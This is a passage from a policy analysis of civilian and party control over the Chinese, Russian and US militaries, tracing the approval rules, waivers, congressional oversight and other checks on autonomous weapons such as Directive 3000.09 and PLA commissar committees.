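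The system also determines who decides inside the commission. According to a Chinese article that Snape cites, the CMC's unpublished work rules require the chairman's approval for troop operations, senior appointments and the development or import of major weapons. The chairman must sign every document issued in the commission's name. The vice-chairmen, who are generals, "assist" him and need permission to leave Beijing on troop inspections. Mulvenon recalls in *The Cult of Xi and the Rise of the CMC Chairman Responsibility* that vice-chairmen had so much independence under Jiang and Hu that some people joked about a "vice-chairman responsibility system". If the article describes the work rules accurately, a major new autonomous weapon would need Xi's own approval.

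Mulvenon sees a cult of personality in the way the army promotes the system. In a November 2017 circular, the CMC told soldiers to be loyal to Xi by name and to "never worry him". An article in a party journal credited the system with defeating Lin Biao, the defence minister whom official history accuses of plotting against Mao in 1971, although the constitution did not contain the clause until 1982.

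Snape thinks the system both establishes the chairman's authority and provides channels for carrying information up to him and decisions back down. Most of these rules attach to the office, so a successor could inherit them, but the loyalty campaigns are tied to Xi personally. Outsiders won't know whether the rules or the campaigns matter more until someone else becomes chairman.

### Party, committee or leader?

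Under the slogan, the army answers to the Party, but a party of about a hundred million members cannot issue an order. Its charter lets the Central Committee choose the Central Military Commission (CMC), so on paper the CMC chairman answers to the committee. The committee used this power against a sitting chairman in 1981, when it replaced Hua Guofeng with Deng Xiaoping, although senior leaders had settled the matter beforehand.

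In practice the committee depends heavily on the person it is supposed to supervise. The Politburo convenes it, and the general secretary convenes the Politburo. The committee's military members owe their promotions to the chairman. Anyone who canvassed for Xi's removal would also risk being accused of "trampling on" the Chairman Responsibility System, the charge that the army's newspaper made against two senior generals in January 2026.

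In May 1989, the army obeyed the chairman of the CMC over the party's general secretary. Zhao Ziyang, the general secretary, opposed imposing martial law in Beijing. The army moved in anyway on the authority of Deng, who chaired the CMC but no longer sat on the Central Committee. Xi holds both posts, so the same conflict could not arise today.

The legitimate principal in China is therefore the chairman, for as long as the Central Committee leaves him in place. Soldiers owe obedience to the Party, but under the rules they can learn what the Party wants only from the chairman. If Xi's interests diverged from the Party's, an officer who sided with the Party would be disobeying its rules.

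### Russia: a president without a ruling party

Russia has no counterpart to the Gutian principle. Its constitution forbids any compulsory ideology and makes the elected president supreme commander-in-chief, a role the president kept under the 2020 amendments. Soldiers swear loyalty to their fatherland, the Russian Federation, and promise to observe its constitution and obey their commanders. Based on these texts alone, Russia would belong in the same category as the United States.

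The Russian president has much wider powers. Under Russia's law on defence, *Об обороне* (1996), the president approves the military doctrine, the arms programme and the plan for using the forces, and appoints all generals. The upper house of parliament decides whether troops may fight abroad, while the lower house passes defence laws and considers the budget. Changes to the law have sometimes come after the events they cover. In November 2022 legislators gave the president the power to create volunteer units and backdated it to 24 February, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

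Russia's parliament can remove a president only for treason or another grave crime. The lower house must bring the charge, the supreme court must find elements of a crime, the constitutional court must approve the procedure, and two-thirds of each house must agree. If a president dies or cannot serve, the prime minister takes over until an election, which must be held within three months.

The Soviet army was the Communist Party's army, but its oath pledged loyalty to the people, the motherland and the Soviet government without mentioning the party. An analyst who relied on the oath would therefore have missed who controlled the army. Scholars disagreed about how party control worked. Roman Kolkowicz thought the party and the officers were bound to clash, while Timothy Colton, according to *Russia's Passive Army* (Taylor 2001), did not think conflict was inherent in the relationship. After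 the failed coup of August 1991, the party lost power and its organisations left the barracks. This left the army with no organisation above it that could choose a leader, command through him and outlast him. A military-political directorate returned in 2018, but it belongs to the defence ministry.

Taylor set out to explain why the officers did not then take power themselves. During the 1990s the forces shrank by almost two-thirds, their budget fell by 62 per cent, and most officers were regularly paid late. Standard theories predicted a coup. Taylor attributes the army's restraint to a long-standing belief among officers that it is not their place to decide who rules. Russia's last successful military coup was in 1801, and in a 1997 survey of 1,200 officers, 78 per cent said the military should stay out of domestic politics. A common alternative explanation is that rival security forces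 held the army in check, but Taylor answers that these forces were shrinking too and that similar obstacles have not prevented coups elsewhere.

This belief discourages officers from seizing power, but they can hold it and still not know who the rightful ruler is. In September 1993 President Boris Yeltsin dissolved parliament. Parliament declared his decree unconstitutional and appointed the vice-president, Alexander Rutskoy, in his place, and Rutskoy named his own defence minister. The army tried to stay neutral, but after fighting broke out in Moscow it stormed the parliament building on Yeltsin's written order. Taylor calls this "military arbitration", meaning that civilians force the army to choose between two claimants.

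Taylor argues that the army chose the legitimate head of state. This is doubtful, because under the constitution then in force a president who used his powers to dissolve parliament lost those powers immediately. The officers obeyed Yeltsin because they were used to regarding him as commander-in-chief. Two months after the army settled the dispute in his favor, voters approved the present constitution, including the clause that defines the supreme command, which Yeltsin's side had drafted.

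Control has since become more personal. Zoltan Barany's *Democratic Breakdown and the Decline of the Russian Military* (2007) describes how parliament lost its role in supervising the forces, leaving the president almost the only civilian in charge. Vladimir Putin dominates the largest party without answering to it, and the security services that watch the officers report to him. Impeaching him would require findings from judges he nominates. When he asked in February 2022 for permission to use troops abroad, no member of the upper house voted against it. Taylor's evidence ends in 1999, so it cannot show whether officers who have spent their careers under Putin would give the same loyalty to a successor they barely knew.

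### The title and the controls

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commands | The elected president | The CMC chairman, who also leads the party | The elected president |
| Ground of obedience | The Constitution | The Communist Party's leadership | The state and its constitution |
| Who can overrule the commander | Congress by law, and the courts | The Central Committee, on paper | Parliament and the courts, on paper |
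| Who can remove the commander | Voters, Congress, or the vice-president and cabinet with Congress's support | The Central Committee for the party post, the legislature for the state post | Voters, or parliament with the approval of two courts |
| Main difficulty | The president and Congress may disagree | Only the chairman can say what the Party wants | No institution besides the presidency has a hold on the army |

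The table lists the people who have the right to command, but others may hold the actual power. From 2008 to 2012 Dmitry Medvedev was Russia's president and therefore its supreme commander, yet most observers believed that Putin, then prime minister, made the final decisions. An officer who took an order from Medvedev was still obeying the legitimate principal, even if Putin had made the decision.

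The gap between the right to command and the means of doing so was more dangerous in August 1991. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995) describes how the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, joined a conspiracy to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, the legitimate leader. The plotters isolated Gorbachev at a holiday residence in Crimea and cut him off from the equipment for authorising a nuclear strike. Yazov kept his own set, so for about three days he had the means to command Soviet nuclear weapons and Gorbachev, who had the right to command them, did not. The coup collapsed largely because senior officers would not use force against the civilians who opposed it.

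People control an autonomous weapon through the digital keys that authenticate orders and through the power to change its target list and update its software. A valid key works whether a president, a party chairman or a thief uses it. The Russian defence minister could ask Yeltsin to put an order in writing, but a drone's software runs only the checks its designers built in. An analyst therefore has to find out who issues the keys and whether they stop working when their holder loses office.

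## Tracing delegation and its checks in the US armed forces

The published rules for American autonomous weapons are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which names the officials who must approve such a weapon before it reaches a captain and lists what they must check. The Pentagon issued the first version in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Because the directive is department policy, the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

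Michael Horowitz, the official who handled the directive's 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive is meant to assign decisions to people. Suppose the US Army wants to adopt the drones that the captain launched in the valley.

### What the drone has to allow

The directive's central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment", a flexible standard that it does not define. Other clauses partly specify what the standard requires. A weapon must finish its attacks within the area and time its commander intended, or else break off or request further instructions from an operator. Its controls must show which actions are performed by the operator and which by the machine, and operators need a clear procedure for switching functions off. The army must certify that it has trained the operators. Engineers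 must use software and data that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain.

The captain's box and forty-minute limit would largely meet these demands. The directive's AI principles also call for a way to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but no clause requires anyone to watch the drones after launch or to approve the vehicle they strike.

The Pentagon has described the policy differently in public. In NOTUS's June 2026 news report *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This is wrong in the usual sense of "in the loop", because the directive sets out how to approve autonomous weapons. The official may have meant that a person always decides to launch, which is a much weaker assurance.

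### Who signs

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the drone before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice-chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The under secretaries are civilians whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. At each stage, any one of the three officials can stop the drone by refusing to approve it.

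Before development, they examine the design, checking, for instance, that the way the drone selects targets accounts for the risk to everyone and everything else in the box. They also check that the planned tests are demanding enough given the harm a mistaken attack could do, and they need a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look at results, including those from trials in which an enemy tries to deceive the drone. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogramme it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and somebody must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use.

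These officials approve a type of weapon for certain missions, targets and environments, but they never see the captain's box. Commanders in the field make that decision, and under the directive, they may use the weapon only as its testing and approval allow.

The army needs fresh approval for a later version of the drone if the algorithms, targets, missions, environment or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. A drone that passed its trials in summer would probably need another review before it hunted vehicles in snow. But the directive gives no measure of "substantially", and the service that owns the drone is responsible for resubmitting it. A Pentagon working group advises the services on such questions on request. If engineers update the software every few weeks, the army will have to judge many times whether the changes are substantial,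 usually under pressure to keep the drones flying.

### Which weapons skip the review

Many weapons with some autonomy do not need review by the three officials. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because an operator has selected their targets. Defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as guns that shoot down missiles approaching a crewed ship, are also exempt if they target objects and not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles, and another covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles.

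The captain's drones fit none of these exemptions because they search for something to destroy, but an army could easily bring them close to one. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still decides whether to attack. The directive requires a senior review for any weapon that has an autonomous mode, but it defines the exemption by how the department *intends* the weapon to function. An army that intended to keep an operator in the loop could argue that it needed no review, even if the software still allowed the drone to attack alone. Commanders would still need approval to use that capability, and Feaver's model deals with questions such as whether they would obey that rule.

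A target can also change after an operator selects it. In another of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a human chose.

The review also comes fairly late. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the directive does not cover science and technology work, including laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments. "Fielding" excludes tests and exercises. The army needs both approvals for a weapon that the department develops and then fields, which implies that a drone bought ready-made needs only the later one.

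### Waivers

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defence, the department's second-ranking civilian, to waive them. The waiver clause covers the senior approvals and the criteria for granting them, and sets no time limit. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply, at least on paper.

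Congress has used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), its annual defence policy bill, to demand more information from the Pentagon. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) trace how these demands have grown in *The NDAA*. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The fiscal 2026 act added a section, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* (U.S. Congress), that gives the secretary 30 days to tell the committees about each waiver. The notice must explain the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though the secretary can add a classified annex.

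Basumallik and colleagues recommend a further notice whenever a waiver lasts longer than estimated, because an emergency measure could otherwise continue for years unnoticed. The 30-day delay may matter more. NOTUS reports that US forces made a thousand attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A committee that learned of a waiver four weeks into such a campaign could ask questions, but it could not change how commanders had already used the weapon.

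The public learns much less than the committees. DefenseScoop (2023) repeatedly asked officials which weapons had been through the review, and they would not answer. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but the Pentagon has never directly denied doing so. Outsiders can therefore describe the procedure in detail, but they do not know whether the three officials have ever rejected a weapon.

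### The update due in September 2026

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September. In early December, the 2023 text was still the latest public version, and the Pentagon had not announced what it would change. It may have issued an unpublished revision, in which case the fiscal 2024 act would require it to brief the defence committees.

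A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) worried that a rushed revision would weaken testing and asked for answers to six questions by 26 June:

1. How will the new directive prevent autonomous weapons, and AI systems that recommend targets, from causing attacks on American troops?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use accidents with such weapons to cost the United States its bases and overflight rights in allied countries?
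3. How is it balancing speed against the danger that an enemy manipulates a weapon into hitting friendly forces or civilians?
4. What protects civilians in countries that host US forces?
5. Has the Pentagon told allies about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and how often does it brief them?
6. Who is responsible for reducing harm to civilians, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's existing drone organisation, have staff for it?

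The questions about bases concern a risk that ordinary safety tests can miss. An enemy who tricked an American drone into striking a village in an allied country might get American forces expelled from that country, which would be worth far more to the enemy than the drone. Gallego had not received an answer when NOTUS spoke to him about a week later, before his deadline.

Horowitz is less worried, and told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. That trust seems reasonable about friendly fire, since commanders don't want a weapon that might hit their own side. It is less reassuring about errors that harm foreign civilians, and Horowitz himself wants Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

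### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to turn the directive's review process into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text the committee finished on 10 June. The text would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add specific requirements. Human operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or terminate its action. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and it would have to give its controllers enough data to monitor it and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

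The demand for supervision could be very strict or quite weak in the valley case. If an operator must be able to supervise the drone throughout its flight, the sixth drone's attack would have been unlawful, because jamming had cut the link. The attack would have been allowed if the drone only has to permit supervision while the link works. Jamming would also stop a drone from transmitting its records before it exploded.

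The text bans the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the text would forbid the military to use AI to track or profile individuals in the United States. Basumallik and colleagues note that the text does not mention the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant one.

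The House committee's version gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and contains far less detail, but it is better on one point because it calls for procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating each use of force. This wording would require the Pentagon to work out who must exercise "appropriate judgment", which can otherwise be treated as everybody's general duty.

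Much of the Senate language came from Democrats. Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced most of it, and other parts come from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The Republican majority accepted it into the committee's draft, which passed by 18 votes to 9, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. According to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a motion to move towards debate on the bill failed in the full Senate on 14 July, when it won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. Senators moved to take up the bill again on 27 July. By early December the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed only the House's own bill, and the two chambers had published no agreed text, so the provisions on autonomous weapons are still proposals.

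### A command for autonomous warfare

While Congress argued over the rules, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service will set up its own component of it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, which is due to begin work by 1 October 2027. The team's leaders are Owen West, who was running the Pentagon's unit for buying commercial technology, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Both report directly to Hegseth.

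The American system normally separates the services, which buy weapons and train people, from the combatant commanders, who use them to fight. Directive 3000.09 follows this division, so the army would design and test the captain's drone and submit it for review, and a combatant commander could use it only as approved. The services and the commanders want somewhat different things, so each has a reason to notice the other's mistakes.

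A command with service-like authorities would do some of both jobs. Special Operations Command already does, and the directive gives its commander the same duties as the civilian head of a service. But special forces are a small part of the military, and the new command is supposed to speed up the adoption of drones across all of it. Hegseth wants to put operators in direct contact with the companies that build the drones and to move money and decisions closer to frontline units. If the captain complained that the drones were missing targets, an engineer might loosen the definition of a tracked vehicle within days. Such quick changes would be a great advantage in a war like Ukraine's, but the people who most wanted a change would also be deciding whether it differed "substantially" from what the three officials had approved.

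There is a good argument that the command would improve control. The Pentagon's drone projects are scattered, so each office can blame another. A single four-star commander, subject to Senate confirmation, would give committees one person to question. Hegseth had already taken a step in this direction with a July memo ordering a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). Nothing announced so far removes the senior review.

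The new command could get its powers from Congress or from the secretary, Hegseth. The Senate Armed Services Committee says that its bill permits a command of this kind. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of 30 November for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Under the memo, if Congress passes no legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The memo's deadlines are 31 December for talks with Congress and 7 January 2027 for a nominee for commander. If Hegseth built the command from existing powers, it would still need money from Congress, but Congress would have had no chance to write conditions into a founding law.

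### Congress and the testing office

Congress has the strongest powers of any outside body, but it has trouble finding out what happens after it gives an instruction. The fiscal 2026 act told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed, though the Pentagon had no duty to announce it. The same act orders an assessment of the department's major AI systems but defines "major" as having at least 500 users a year. That definition could exclude software that directs a drone swarm, which might have only 50 users but be among the most dangerous systems the Pentagon owns.

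The other difficulty is that congressional majorities are usually reluctant to embarrass a president of their own party. Even so, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between lawmakers and the Pentagon.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own purchases, and the director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets standards for testing autonomous weapons. But it approves test plans only for major programmes and others placed under its oversight. A cheap drone could fall outside both groups, so the service that wanted it would run the trials itself.

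In late May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46. He wrote in a memo that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The fiscal 2027 budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, Arms Control Today reports, even as the Senate committee proposes to give it new duties over autonomous weapons. Congress could reject this cut, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting the spending bill in mid-November.

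Hegseth's complaint has some basis. Testing takes time, and a drone that arrives two years late may be useless against an enemy who changes tactics every month. Some tests also aren't worth doing. But cutting the staff can make it easier to get away with skipping tests that are. In the earlier example of the tester tempted to skip the snow trials, if a smaller staff catches a quarter of all omissions instead of half, the expected penalty falls from 3 to 1.5. That is less than the gain of 2, so the tester is better off skipping the trials. The figures are invented, but a smaller staff will weaken the deterrent unless the office was wasting half of its effort before.

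### Inspectors, lawyers and judges

The Pentagon's inspector general investigates waste, abuse and rule-breaking in the department. The defence secretary can block an inquiry on national security grounds but must tell Congress. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen of his counterparts at other agencies. The White House cited "changing priorities". That September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled the dismissals unlawful because the president had not given Congress 30 days' notice and a proper explanation, but she declined to reinstate anyone. On 30 September 2025 Hegseth announced limits on complaints, including anonymous ones, to inspectors general. He said people had used the system as a weapon against commanders.

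The office kept working. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee jointly asked it to examine Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss planned air strikes in Yemen. In December 2025 it reported that he had broken department rules by sending information about the strikes from his personal phone and had put the mission at risk. Hegseth called the report a total exoneration. He kept his job, and nobody with the power to punish the breach did so.

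Military lawyers review a weapon before development and again before fielding, and later advise commanders on particular attacks. They can rarely veto anything, so their influence depends on commanders expecting to be asked why they ignored legal advice. Federal law forbids defence officials to interfere with the independent advice of the services' top lawyers, but it does not protect those lawyers from dismissal.

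On 21 February 2025 Hegseth moved to replace the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force. He said he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks" to a president's orders. The same evening Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Charles Q. Brown, and Hegseth removed the navy's top officer and the air force's second-ranking officer. Hegseth said new leadership would focus on fighting wars. In August he dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, after the agency produced a sceptical early assessment of the damage from American air strikes on Iran two months before. Officials gave "loss of confidence" as the reason.

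All of these officers served at the president's pleasure, and replacing them was lawful. In Feaver's terms, it even demonstrated civilian control, since it reminded the military that civilians can punish. But those replaced included lawyers and intelligence officers, who help tell leaders what is going wrong. If such officers come to expect dismissal for unwelcome advice, civilian leaders will get more obedience but less information. A lawyer who doubts that an autonomous weapon can tell an ambulance from a gun carriage now has more reason to understate that doubt. Outsiders have no good way to know whether this has happened in any weapons review.

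Of the checks on the armed forces, judges intervene least in combat decisions. Captain Little had to pay damages in 1804 for an unlawful seizure, but a modern captain would probably never face such a suit. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory, which American cruise missiles had destroyed in 1998. It held that judges cannot second-guess a president's decision to attack. In 2017 the same court dismissed a suit by relatives of Yemenis killed in a drone strike. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this, but asked who would check the executive if judges would not, and called congressional oversight "a joke". Courts martial can still try an officer who uses a weapon criminally, but only if a commander or military prosecutor brings the charge.

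### The press

In Feaver's terms, journalists are a fire alarm because they can alert civilian leaders to problems in the military. The Pentagon has made this reporting harder. In October 2025 it required reporters to acknowledge that they could lose their building passes for seeking unauthorised information. Officials defended the rules as common sense and necessary to protect secrets. Nearly every major news organisation refused to sign, and their reporters handed in their passes on 15 October.

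Leaks have continued. West and Strasiser signed their memo about the new command on 30 November 2026, and Vincent published its contents two days later. But a one-page memo about deadlines is easy to understand and pass on, while a reporter who obtained the file that defines a "tracked vehicle" would need an expert to interpret it. The secrecy about individual weapons did not begin with the recent restrictions, since officials were already refusing to discuss the senior reviews in 2023, under a different president.

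### Two black boxes

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, calls this combination a "double black box" (*The Double Black Box*, 2025). The outer box is the secrecy of national security agencies, which keeps the public and most of Congress from seeing what they do. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its users may not be able to follow. Democracies have long coped with the outer box by giving access to a few trusted people on everyone else's behalf, such as cleared members of Congress, inspectors general and government lawyers. Deeks worries that these people can now have access and still not learn why a system did what it did. That makes it hard to tell whether the agency acted lawfully and competently, or to demand reasons from it.

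After the strike in the valley, a senator with the right clearance could read the captain's order and the approval papers. The senator would learn that the drone had rated the object 91 per cent likely to be a tracked military vehicle, but perhaps not what the software based that rating on.

Deeks proposes a law on high-risk uses of AI in national security, modelled on the covert action law, under which the president approves an operation and the intelligence committees are notified. The notices of waivers are a modest version of the same idea. Such a law would help with the outer box, the secrecy around national security programs. For the inner box, the opacity of the AI itself, the best available substitute for an explanation is a large number of realistic tests. An inspector who can't follow a network's reasoning can still count how often it mistakes a tractor for a gun carriage in snow.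 The cuts to the testing office therefore seem more serious for autonomous weapons than for tanks or trucks, whose faults an engineer can usually trace by taking them apart.

The DKI APCSS paper argues that AI decisions can be easier to trace than human ones, a fair reminder that accountability was already difficult before AI. But investigators can question a pilot and compare the answers with the pilot's training and orders, and the pilot can be punished for lying. Deeks's argument depends only on overseers understanding AI systems less well than they understand people, which is plausible for now.

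### How strong the checks remain

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, although it accepted that the department was serious about having a policy. The Pentagon publishes the directive, so critics can assess it and anyone can look up which officials must sign off. Neither China nor Russia has published a comparable document.

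The other US checks also compare well, even in their present condition. An opposition senator can challenge the defence secretary by name in a public letter. A judge ruled against the president over the inspectors general, and the inspector general's office reported findings against the defence secretary, its own superior. Reporters still obtain internal memos. A leader can remove a check that belongs to their own organisation with one instruction, but a president who wanted to silence all of these bodies would have to win several disputes at once, some in public, because the bodies have separate legal foundations and answer to different people.

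The weakness in this case is that independent bodies can report a problem without anyone acting on it. Reyes found the dismissals unlawful, but Storch stayed dismissed. The committees can receive a proper notice of a waiver and do nothing. Since 2025 the executive has mainly reduced the information available, by removing people who produce it, and only Congress can legislate and pay to restore it. If the final defence bill omits the Senate's provisions, the approval rules for autonomous weapons will stay in a document that the Pentagon can rewrite alone.

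## Tracing delegation and its checks in the Chinese armed forces

China has no published counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot name the officials who would have to approve the captain's drones. They know much more about how the Communist Party runs a military unit. The party's rules are decades older than military AI, and they would apply to a decision to use an autonomous weapon as they do to any other decision.

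### Two equals and a committee

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, has political officers from the company upwards. Major Yuhan Lim, the Singaporean officer who sees merit in the system, lists a political instructor for a company, a political director for a battalion and a political commissar for a regiment or larger unit. The commissar and commander are equals. The unit's party committee is above them both, and its standing committee of five or six leading members settles all "major issues", including military ones. The commissar is usually the committee's secretary and the commander its deputy secretary. The commander then carries out the military decisions, and the commissar carries out the political ones, which include party discipline and education.

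In a Chinese unit, the captain in the valley would serve alongside a political instructor, and the drones' mission might come from a regiment whose standing committee had agreed on it. At regimental level, the commissar gives the commander's superior an opinion of the commander, though not a formal grade, so a commander who wants promotion has good reason to listen to the commissar. In an emergency, the commander may decide alone and report to the committee afterwards, though Yuhan Lim concedes that "emergency" is ambiguous.

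Many commissars have operational experience because they began their careers on the command track. During a clash with Vietnam in 1988, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* directed the battle in place of the captain. The navy now requires commissars to pass examinations in naval operations, and since 2018 they have been able to serve as "mission commanders". Some scholars think that commanders outrank commissars in practice, although the evidence is uncertain.

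Mission command is difficult under this arrangement. Subordinates can use their own judgment only if they know what their superior wants, and here two superiors may want different things. A commander who tries something unusual is also watched by a colleague whose opinion will reach headquarters. Yuhan Lim answers that most military decisions are not made under fire and often improve when a second person examines them. He adds that Western commanders already accept limits from military lawyers and foreign policy advisers.

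His answer works better for autonomous weapons than for most others, because the most important choices come before launch, when there is time to argue. A political officer who asked why the box ran so close to a village would be a check that the American captain lacks. But the party trains political officers to look for disloyalty and low morale, so few would think to ask how closely an object must resemble a tracked vehicle before the drone attacks it.

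Discipline inspectors provide another line of reporting, to the Central Military Commission's own discipline inspection body, which since 2016 has stationed teams in the commission's departments and the regional theatre commands. In July 2026 Xi appointed Zhang Shuguang, a veteran anti-corruption officer, to run that body, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026). The inspectors can end a general's career, which few American inspectors can do. They are independent of the commanders they investigate, but they depend on Xi, as do the commanders and the commissars. No opposition senator, judge or reporter outside this hierarchy can force its leaders to explain what a weapon did.

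### Who could overrule a recommendation

Suppose that, three days before an attack, software at regimental headquarters proposes search boxes for sixty drones. The standing committee could treat the plan as a major issue, and the commissar could object to one of the boxes. If the software instead finds a missile launcher that will move within a minute, the committee cannot meet in time, so the commander would have to use the emergency power and explain the decision later.

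As software speeds up the fighting, more decisions will resemble the missile launcher case. This could shift authority from the committee to the commander without any change to the party's rules. The committee could regain some of it by deciding in advance which targets the software may propose and how much risk to civilians is acceptable, much as the captain does with the box. These are inferences from rules written for human staffs. No published Chinese text explains who prevails if the commander trusts the software and the commissar does not.

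Shared command also gives officers a reason to accept the software's recommendations. Yuhan Lim warns that either officer may suppress doubts to avoid conflict with the other. If the software has already recommended a plan, an officer who objects has to disagree with both a colleague and the software, and will have to answer for any missed opportunity.

### The promise in the army's newspaper

The *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, gives a simpler answer, that the commander decides. Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, measured how often the newspaper says this. He collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and searched their full text for Chinese terms related to AI, command and party control, which left about 57,000. He then sorted these by theme using combinations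 of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or the responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides".

The number of such articles rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number that mention AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513. The affirmations' share of AI coverage therefore rose only slightly, from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Most of the increase in their number came from the newspaper's growing coverage of AI, but enthusiasm for AI did not displace them.

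Jaehwan Lim also found that articles defended human command in operational terms far more often than in terms of party control, by well over 20 to one. They argue that only a human commander can bear the responsibility of war, but seldom that commanders are indispensable because they represent the Party. He warns against reading too much into the ratio, since in China an argument about professional duty can also serve a political purpose. The ratio also calls for caution because almost any article about fighting will mention commanders and battlefields, while a writer can take the Party's leadership for granted.

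Nothing appears in the *PLA Daily* without official permission. A translator's note to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article from the newspaper's issue of 21 January 2025, adds that most of its readers are serving soldiers and members of the People's Armed Police. The newspaper is therefore good evidence of what the leadership wants soldiers to hear, but not of whether officers believe it or how they treat an AI recommendation in practice. Because the promise appears in articles rather than regulations, the leadership could drop it without repealing anything.

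Some of the articles also overstate how much control humans have in practice. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), a report on one of them, quotes the newspaper that published it as arguing that even autonomous missile defences typically rely on human operators for final decisions. But many navies have close-range guns that can fire at incoming missiles by themselves once the crew has switched them to automatic.

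An older study of the same newspaper gives a less settled picture. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), by a colonel in Japan's ground forces, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023. It found that 132 discussed the military use of AI, which the PLA calls "intelligentization". Of these, 40 dealt with decision-making, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with influencing what people think and 10 with knowing what is happening on the battlefield.

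Some contributors expected AI to take over decisions in three phases. It would first help commanders, for instance by finding similar battles in history. It would then write whole operational plans from a commander's guidance, and finally dominate decisions from planning through combat. Those who found this likely cited AI models' high marks in American examinations and reasoned that AI might soon surpass most commanders. Others replied that humans would remain supreme for the foreseeable future, because AI could approach human intelligence but not yet exceed it.

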